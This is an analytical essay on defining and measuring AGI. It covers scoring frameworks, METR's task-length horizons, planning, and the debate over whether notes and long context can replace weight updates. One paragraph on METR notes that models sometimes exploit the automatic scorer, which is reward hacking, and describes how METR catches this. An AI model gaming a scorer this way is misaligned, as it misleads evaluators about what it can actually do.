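Critics accept that learning speed matters but doubt that it is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls efficient skill acquisition a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes the useful structure a system already has from how efficiently it gains more for the energy it spends. A deployed system that has stopped learning gains no more structure, so its efficiency is zero, but the paper still counts the structure it has as intelligence. This seems closer to ordinary usage. A retired surgeon who no longer learns anything new is still good at surgery, and most people would count some of that skill as intelligence.

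Some people in AI also make learning part of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that if AGI meant a mind that already knew how to do every job, no human would qualify, because people lack most of that knowledge and rely on continual learning. He pictures a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old, then learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), uses "real AGI" for a system that can keep learning and so take on tasks nobody trained it for.

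One objection is that Sutskever and Herd are describing something different from AGI, and stronger. A fixed model that did nearly every office job as well as experienced staff would transform the economy whether or not anyone called it "real" AGI. I think the two standards are different, but a system could meet either one and fail the other, and which is stronger depends on when you test. On its first day, Sutskever's learner can't practise medicine, while a fixed model with medical training might be able to. Ten years later, the learner may be able to do any job, including some that didn't exist when it was released.

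The history of the term gives Sutskever and Herd some support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". It then appeared in the title of a 2007 book, where the goal was systems that could learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. Learning was therefore part of the idea early on, and most definitions that leave it out came later, though this history doesn't oblige anyone to keep using the term this way.

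### Memory as a tenth of the score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they turn to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They adapt it into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system is AGI when it reaches 100%. Their scores for two OpenAI models, released in 2023 and 2025, are:

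| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

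These scores record how the models did at the time and aren't a guide to the best models of late 2026. The most important row here is the row of zeros, for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as the capability to "continually learn new information" and divide it into forming associations (4%), remembering the gist of stories and events (3%), and remembering things word for word (3%). In typical questions, the system has to recall the name of someone it met yesterday or an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. In another, it has to format a balance sheet to match a new standard that came up during the week.

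The framework also covers learning within a session but gives it much less weight. "Adaptation", a part of on-the-spot reasoning, means working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in a card-sorting test where the examiner says only "right" or "wrong". It is worth 1% of the score, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten times as much weight to remembering afterwards, while Chollet's definition would put nearly all the weight on abilities like adaptation.

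The bookkeeper could pass the balance-sheet question if somebody had recorded the new standard in the notes file. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and that workarounds can hide its absence. They call using huge context windows in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion", and they don't accept document retrieval as a substitute for integrated memory either. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights as one possible form of proper memory, so the definition doesn't strictly require new weights, but a notes file probably wouldn't earn the full 10%.

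A system that scored zero on memory storage and perfectly on everything else would score 90% overall, and would not be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. They discuss a nearly identical case and say that "amnesia" would severely limit such a system despite its high score.

### Equal weights and a human template

Memory is necessary under this definition because AGI means a score of 100%. A system that falls short anywhere isn't AGI, whether the missing ability is worth 10%, as memory is, or 1%. For example, a system that was perfect except for keeping a musical beat, which is worth 1%, would score 99% and not qualify. The weights affect how close to AGI a system appears to be, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

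Equal weights look odd for measuring distance to AGI. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on storage. It gets nine points for speed and loses none for being unable to retain anything between sessions. Reynolds asks whether such a system is generally intelligent at all.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores in the first place, because a total lets strengths make up for a complete failure. He uses a family of averages instead:

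AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, each out of 100. When p is 1, the overall score is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the overall score more. Fourati calculates the overall score for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24% (he starts from 58% instead of 57%). By my calculation, the system that is perfect except for storage drops from 90% to a little under 40%.

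That is a more plausible figure for something with total amnesia, but the method has its own arbitrary parts. Fourati chose the range of p, and he has to replace each zero with a tiny positive number because the formula fails at zero, which affects the stricter averages. His measure would also lower a system's score just as much for being deaf as for being unable to remember. It treats all ten abilities as essential, so it doesn't help to decide which of them are.

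Deafness shows the problem with taking the human template too literally. A deaf mathematician would lose most or all of the 10% for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, so many well-educated adults would fall short of it. If people can be generally intelligent without hearing, there must be a further reason to require long-term storage in a machine. The best reason is probably that so much else depends on memory. Someone who can't hear can read instead, but someone who can't retain anything will struggle in almost any new job. However, this reason concerns what a system can accomplish, which is the basis of performance definitions, and it is weaker if notes can do for a machine what memory does for people.

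The evidence behind the template also comes from people. Fourati points out that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and takes this to mean that the abilities support one another. Even if this is true of brains, it doesn't follow for machines, whose abilities are much more uneven. GPT-5, for example, scores 10% for mathematics and 0% for storage. Universal intelligence avoids the human template, but nobody can calculate it, and Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score especially well on it, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

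### What Google DeepMind asks of learning

Shane Legg is also an author of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. His 2007 paper defined intelligence with a formula and deliberately did not list the capacities it needs, but the new framework lists ten "cognitive faculties", including learning and memory. Learning is acquiring knowledge or skills, and memory is keeping them over time. A system that can recall old facts but can't update them fails at learning, and one that takes in a new fact but loses it by the next week fails at memory.

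The framework names six kinds of learning that an AGI should be able to use:

- forming concepts from examples
- associating things that occur together
- learning from rewards and punishments
- learning by watching others
- learning a skill through practice
- learning language, including programming languages

According to a footnote, many current systems learn only in training or within their context, but for "truly robust and adaptive behavior" they should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time, perhaps through continuous learning. Memory includes remembering to carry out a plan at the right moment and discarding information that is wrong or out of date. The bookkeeper would need both abilities by December, when its notes would be full of audit reminders to act on and old exchange rates to discard.

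Unlike the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, the DeepMind paper doesn't specify how a system must do any of this. It proposes testing whole systems, including built-in tools, and is explicitly neutral about how memory works, so a notes file that comes with the product would count as part of its memory. The paper acknowledges that a history quiz no longer tests what a system remembers if the system can look up dates on the internet. As a partial solution, it suggests giving the people in the comparison group the same tools. The bookkeeper would then be compared with a person who may also keep notes.

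The framework ranks a system on each faculty separately, against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and gives no total score that could hide a weakness. By this standard, a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. A system with no lasting memory would therefore fail, however good it was at mathematics. The comparison needs some care, though, because half of all people are below the median on any given faculty, and few are above it on all ten.

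The authors are cautious about what a low rank would mean, because they think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for artificial systems. They say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work. That is currently hard to do for learning, one of the areas where the authors found large gaps in the available tests.

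## How far ahead must a general intelligence be able to plan?

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also lists planning as a faculty, among the "executive functions" that help a person or a system pursue a goal. But some plans reach much further ahead than others, and most people who can plan an afternoon could not plan a hospital. A definition of AGI that requires planning is therefore incomplete until it specifies how far ahead the system must plan. The same is true of a performance definition whose tasks include long projects.

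### A threshold for every length of task

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, replaces the single threshold with a series. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. Only the experts are on the clock, and the system can take as long as it likes. His examples include:

| Time t | What the system must do better than most experts |
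|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects in a picture, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, justify an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, become proficient with new software |
| 1 month | Found a start-up, supervise a large project, become proficient in a new field |
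| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He stops the scale at a year because longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, nearly always break down into parts that people can do without knowing the whole. He also extends the scale to groups, and thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

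The main definitions of AGI don't specify how far ahead a system must plan, but each implies a length. In practice, the definition in OpenAI's Charter implies planning over months. A 1-hour AGI might be enough for the Charter's "economically valuable work" if each task is counted separately, because Ngo puts most tasks in white-collar jobs at that level. But employers rarely pay for isolated hours of work. An hour spent cleaning up supplier records in April is valuable because the company will change its accounting software in September, and somebody has to recognize that in April. If a person divides the year's work into hour-long tasks, assigns them and combines the results, that person is doing some of the most valuable work in the firm, and the system isn't "highly autonomous", as the Charter requires.

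Chen and colleagues' standard of "almost all cognitive tasks" would require a 1-year AGI. Bostrom's superintelligence must beat the best human brains at science, and Ngo places new scientific discoveries at the one-month level. DeepMind's faculties are harder to match to a length of time, because few people in the comparison group would take a month-long test. A system could probably outrank most of that group on shorter planning tests without ever having planned more than a day ahead.

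### How METR measures length

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of its tasks. A task's length is the average time the professionals took when they succeeded (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very slow attempts). METR then runs a model on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

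A task counts as long only if it is one coherent piece of work. METR says that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, a year of bookkeeping is a one-day task if each day's work is separate. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where every repair exposes another fault that nobody can understand without remembering the earlier repairs.

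The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. In 2023, Ngo's rough guess for his own scale was tenfold growth every eighteen months.

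A system with a one-week horizon on METR's chart isn't necessarily a 1-week AGI, though. A t-AGI has to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, whereas a system reaches a given horizon on METR's chart by succeeding half the time on mainly technical tasks of that length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a system could handle programming tasks that take a week but only tasks that take minutes in some other field.

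Even within programming, the longest horizons are uncertain. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of such tasks for the best models. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR hasn't declared the problem solved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

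The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

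Software scores METR's tasks, so a model can sometimes cheat by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work (reward hacking). METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. A published horizon therefore depends partly on how much cheating METR catches.

### Shorter horizons on real work

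AI companies have started to publish figures for their own staff's work, and these are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure would be lower without his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that projections from METR's chart are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, and concludes that the chart is badly misleading about real work.

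Part of that gap comes from how people count hours. METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. The same task would then count as ten hours at METR and one hour at OpenAI. Dividing by ten still leaves a factor of three or four, which is too large to ignore. METR's own tests also suggest that the remaining gap is real, since models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

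### Planning ability or fewer errors?

Models finish much longer tasks than they did in 2023, but that alone doesn't show that they plan better. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it will finish 90% of the time. It can then complete much longer tasks simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

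The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data in 2025. He proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, so its success has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does:

P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here P(t) is the chance that an AI system finishes a task of length t, and T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. The system finishes a task of length T₅₀ half the time, one twice as long a quarter of the time, and so on. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so the steady doublings of the horizon that METR measured might come only from a steady fall in the failure rate.

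This account makes a prediction that METR's figures can test. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. The table compares this prediction with METR's first published estimates for three models. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's original set of tasks, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January.

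| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 minutes | 280 minutes | 63 minutes |

The prediction is too high each time, and by more for the newer models. The confidence intervals are wide, so chance could explain some of this. METR (2026) also made a correction in March that cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, but a cut of that size is far too small to close the gap for either Claude model.

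By OpenAI's figures, its agents completed more long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. Agents that completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should therefore have completed about 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 35%. In March the rule would have predicted 5%, and they completed 13%.

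In both datasets, models fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than they would at a constant failure rate.

Differences between tasks can produce this pattern. A model could have a constant failure rate on each task, but a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%, which happen to involve something it is bad at. On 27-minute tasks, it would fail many of the second kind, so its overall success rate would be 80%. On tasks of about 289 minutes, it would fail nearly all of the second kind but still complete most of the first, so its overall success rate would be 50%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both of METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 without assuming that any task requires special ability to plan.

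There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR found that, on tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random and at the same rate on every task, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. OpenAI's agents also succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the company's inference and serving software. The kind of work seems to affect success at least as much as its length does.

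A task's length is an uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as those that take 30. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both fall in that range, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon by many minutes. The 0.32 rule may fail partly because the 80% figures are so sensitive to these changes.

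If long tasks needed a separate planning ability that models lacked, success rates should fall faster than the constant-failure rule predicts once tasks become long enough to need it. So far they have fallen more slowly, which is evidence against a sudden limit somewhere between an hour and a day, at least in technical work. This doesn't show that planning is unnecessary, because models may have been getting better at it all along, and the longest test tasks may be unusually suitable for AI.

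Planning can fail for different reasons than execution. Ngo predicted in 2023 that by the end of 2025 AI would write better multi-step plans than any individual could across many domains, while the best people would remain better at pursuing a plan robustly over several days. He didn't think the written plans would be worth much, since the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge for single steps. Small errors may accumulate, or the agents may lose track of the plan. Researchers could test whether a model's weakness is in planning or execution by giving it an expert's plan and giving its own plan to a competent person. If the model does much better with the expert's plan, its weakness was in planning.

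METR's November tests suggest that judgement may be a bigger obstacle than either continual learning or long-horizon planning. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even a model that can stay on task for a week needs to choose a task worth doing.

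### Does planning need a model of the world?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that better language models will achieve general intelligence. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains, he thinks a system needs a world model, a learned model of how one action leads to another. With a world model, a system can simulate different sequences of actions and compare their outcomes before acting. Today's language models learn to predict the next token of text, and he doesn't expect that training to give them a world model, however large they become.

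LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract state that keeps the gist without the detail, and predicts that state instead of every word or pixel. This matters more as plans get longer. Nobody can predict in April what each invoice in September will look like, but a planner can predict that the software vendor will probably be late, and act on that. People also plan at several levels at once, breaking "launch in a new market" into steps and each step into smaller ones, which researchers call hierarchical planning. Supporters of world models suspect that language models are unreliable on long tasks because they model cause and effect poorly.

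LeCun is surely right that planning requires predicting consequences, since a planner can't choose between two futures without some idea of what each would be like. It is much less clear that language models can't learn to do this from text. Transformer acknowledges that language models had to build complex representations to predict language as well as they do. The alternative is still at an early stage. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command without having seen them before, but simulated planning of this kind is limited to fairly short, specific tasks, and language models can handle much longer ones.

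METR's tasks may make models look better at planning than they are, however. A programmer who isn't sure whether a change will work can run the program and find out, so a model can get a long way by trial and error with little foresight. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's account of how its tasks differ from real ones. Very few of them penalize mistakes, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and none involves other autonomous agents. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, given that OpenAI's figures for real research also rose steeply between March and October. But he has identified the conditions under which foresight matters most. For example, a company that changes its accounting software before an audit can't redo the year if the audit fails.

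Training is also harder under those conditions. Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can check results quickly and automatically, as in programming and mathematics. A plan that takes six months to succeed or fail gives the developer only one result in that time. Ngo mentions this as one reason to expect long tasks to be difficult. He also mentions the computing power they need and that a model drifts further from familiar situations the longer it works. One reader replied that developers could train models mostly on shorter tasks and finish with a little practice on longer ones. The growth in METR's horizons offers some support for this, but only for work whose results a computer can check.

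### Using in week ten what you found in week one

Some long tasks can't be done without learning. Suppose the accounting change takes ten weeks. In the first week, the bookkeeper discovers that the old software rounds every line of an invoice separately. In the tenth week, the totals in the two systems differ by a few pence. If the bookkeeper has forgotten about the rounding, they may spend days looking for an error that doesn't exist instead of explaining the difference at once. The plan also has to change as the bookkeeper makes discoveries, because nobody could have scheduled time for a rounding problem they didn't know about.

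A reader commenting on Ngo's post argued that this kind of learning, rather than the length of a task, is the real difficulty. He had once helped to design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had developed a set of concepts for this particular device that no book or website could have given him. They let him immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser. He expected that AI would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month. But he thought a month of original lidar research would remain beyond language models until somebody invented new algorithms.

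Ngo agreed that one-month tasks wouldn't all become possible at once, but he expected this to happen over a shorter period than the reader did. He also pointed out that an expert with a month to summarise a novel would build up a rich set of concepts about it, so the two tasks have more in common than they seem to.

Neither of them could have settled this in 2023, and METR's newer results only partly help. The people METR times start with little or no knowledge of the project, like new hires, so they spend part of their week learning it. A model with fixed weights that completes the same task either learned what it needed as it worked or already knew enough. The lidar designer favours the second explanation, at least for the coding assistants of 2023, because he thinks most programming tasks resemble something on the internet. A success rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.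 A better test would use projects with rules that appear nowhere in the training data and that the model can discover only by doing the work.

Any such project requires continual learning in the broad sense introduced at the start, because the system must retain its discoveries for as long as the project lasts. It requires new weights only if the system can't record those discoveries adequately in notes. A rule about rounding fits on one line, but the lidar designer's sense of how all the parts of his device work together would be much harder to write down.

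Task length also leaves out the learning that people do before a task begins. The same reader gave the example of the physicist Ed Witten, who can answer some questions about string theory in a second because he spent many years building his intuitions. The reader suggested comparing AI only with people who start out knowing what is widely available on the internet. Ngo wasn't convinced that this mattered much, since most human knowledge is online. It probably matters a lot for jobs inside a firm. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because that employee already knows the project. After ten years at a company, a finance director may need only ten seconds to see that a payment looks wrong, and Ngo's scale would count that as a ten-second task.

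## Can a long context and written notes replace changes to the weights?

The lidar designer's worry applies to any model whose weights are fixed. If some of what a worker learns can't be written down, a model that relies on notes will never learn it, however long its context window. Whether the worry is justified depends on what a language model can do with the text it is given.

### How a transformer reads its context

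Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list based on the tokens before it. The word "bank" starts with the same list in every document. After a few layers, the list for "bank" in "the supplier's bank" reflects that this bank holds money.

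Tokens pass information to one another through attention. In every layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are shorter lists of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and takes in a mixture of their values:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ ÷ √d)

Here q is the current token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of each key. The attention weights aᵢ add up to 1, and the tokens whose keys match the query most closely get the largest weights. If the bookkeeper is coding an invoice, attention can pick out the line about that supplier in the notes file.

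The weights determine how the model calculates queries, keys and values, and they stay the same throughout a session. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. This cache contains everything the model retains from what it has read in the session.

Within one pass through the model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. When layer 4 processes the 72nd token, it can use the lower layers' output for the 12th token, but not layer 7's. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so however long the text is, the model has only 80 sequential steps to get from the raw words to the next token.

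Writing lets a model take more steps in sequence than it has layers. After an 80-layer model picks a token, it adds the token to the text and runs through its layers again, so a conclusion that took 80 layers to reach becomes an input to layer 1. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can take up to 800,000 steps in sequence. But each token carries little of what the model computed. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the model picks it using a list of thousands of numbers.

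### What Byrnes means by real continual learning

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that no context window or system of notes can replace what he calls "real" continual learning. His main examples are the human brain, AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and an earlier program that learned to play Atari games. Each has a rule that permanently changes its internal settings, and each gets better the longer it runs. They can start out knowing almost nothing and become experts, building new ideas on earlier ones, and they can discover strategies that nobody showed them.

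Byrnes thinks people who propose longer context windows are solving the easier problem of losing track of information. The bookkeeper can look up in a notes file that a supplier bills in two currencies. But Byrnes argues that notes can't give a teenager what twenty years in a profession would, and that no amount of context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

He imagines sealing a data centre full of geniuses for the equivalent of a century. Human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He expects that language models with fixed weights would not produce these, though he allows that future models might match what the humans could do in the first minute.

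This is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. A system could outperform people at most existing jobs, as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI, without founding a science. Byrnes says his argument doesn't rule out language models leading to superintelligence.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote, and people learn continually. So a model might pick up continual learning by imitating them. Byrnes uses a simpler case to argue that this is impossible in practice.

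Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict each move the Atari program makes as it learns *Breakout* over a million rounds, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The transformer may imitate a beginner or an expert well. But the original program would keep improving if it kept playing, because its weights would keep changing. To match that improvement, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary numbers it calculates as it processes its input.

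An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the Atari program's learning rule and run it. No real computer can consider every program, and training a transformer only searches among the computations a transformer can perform. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find the result of millions of updates is to carry them out, and that a system that does so is no longer a fixed model. He believes the same argument applies to reinforcement learning, so rewards can't teach a fixed model to learn continually either.

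Researchers have tried to show that a transformer can keep learning without changes to its weights. Their method, algorithm distillation, trains the transformer on records of another system, the teacher, as it learns. Byrnes objects that the transformers in the papers he has read never outperform their teachers, so they may have learned the teacher's strategies and not its way of learning. He suggests ending the training records while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the transformer outperforms it. This test would need few resources, and a clear success would seriously weaken his argument.

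*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) offers some evidence against him. Its network is trained only on artificial sequences that contain no language, yet it infers the patterns of natural language from context alone. Fixed weights can therefore contain a fairly general procedure for learning. But learning the statistical patterns of a language falls far short of mastering a science, let alone adding to one.

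### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's best-known thought experiment concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. A developer removes every trace of the subject from the training data, trains a model on the rest, and puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model can't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

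His reason is that the concepts build on one another. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. To understand this definition, a reader must know how a matrix acts on a direction, which requires knowing matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model begins every pass with none of these ideas in its weights and has only a limited number of layers in which to build them.

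Byrnes argues that notes wouldn't help, because on the next pass they are more text about ideas the model doesn't have. A human student would need weeks with the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so sentences that meant nothing in the first week would make sense in the third. If she could send her notebook back to herself before the course, it would be of little use.

He also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and that models struggle with unusual private software whose parts interact in complicated ways. Both facts fit his view, and they also fit the weaker view that learning from context works less well than training but has no fixed limit.

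### Mallen's replies

Alex Mallen, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test but disputes that later models must fail it too.

Mallen begins by arguing that a model can get past the limit on sequential steps in a single pass by writing text. Once it has worked out something about matrices, it can write an explanation that its lower layers will process quickly. The cached keys and values for that passage then serve much the same purpose as new weights. Byrnes replies that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's own notes only make the textbook longer. They therefore disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass. Mallen accepts that Byrnes is right if no such text exists, but finds it plausible that one does.

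Byrnes seems to ask too much of a single pass, though. In each pass, the model only has to write a useful next token, which doesn't require grasping the whole subject at once. It can multiply two matrices one entry at a time, using arithmetic it already knows, and write down each result. Once it has noted that a certain matrix flattens a plane into a line, it can use that fact without deriving it again. Byrnes's argument is more convincing for work that uses many new concepts together, such as judging which theorem would be worth proving.

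The limit is also more serious the more layers each new concept takes up. An 80-layer model could build a chain of about 26 concepts in one pass if each takes three layers, but only four if each takes 20. Elementary linear algebra might be ten concepts deep, so it would fit in one pass in the first case but not in the second. Neither Byrnes nor Mallen offers a measurement of how many layers a concept takes.

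Mallen also thinks reinforcement learning can teach a model to write notes for itself. It could learn to find analogies that suit it, to explain one idea in several ways, and to notice when an explanation hasn't worked. *Prosaic Continual Learning* outlines how such training might go. The model does a task and writes notes, then a fresh copy gets the notes and another task, usually similar but sometimes quite different. The reward depends on how well both copies do, minus a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. The essay presents this as an untested sketch.

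One reader of that essay doubted that notes could convey deep skills. He wrote that models can learn the rules of chess from their context, but aren't on track to learn to play as well as the best humans that way, given only as much study as a human needs. The essay's author replied that a model can play a newly invented game passably after reading the rules, and could improve by recording its mistakes. They may both be right, since playing passably is much easier than playing like a grandmaster.

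Mallen's last reply matters most for AGI. He suggests that automating AI research may not require many wholly new concepts, because the well-developed ones in statistics, computer science and machine learning still allow plenty of improvements. The same is probably true of most office work. The bookkeeper has to learn a firm's habits and the occasional tax rule, but doesn't have to invent new concepts. But Mallen also thinks that reinforcement learning teaches this kind of learning inefficiently, and that AI companies may need purpose-built methods before they can automate their research.

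### How to test the disagreement

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) comes closest to Byrnes's experiment. Its largest model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. The researchers showed talkie and smaller models of the same kind examples of Python code, then gave them 100 attempts at each new programming problem. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved with model size, but slowly.

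Byrnes would expect this, but it is weak evidence for his view. The models are small by current standards and were trained on badly scanned books. They were given a handful of examples instead of a textbook, and were not given weeks to write and revise notes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists other models of this kind, with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930, but none is larger. None could replace Byrnes's model either, because mathematicians were already writing about matrices in the 1850s. A later subject, such as the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, would be a better choice for talkie.

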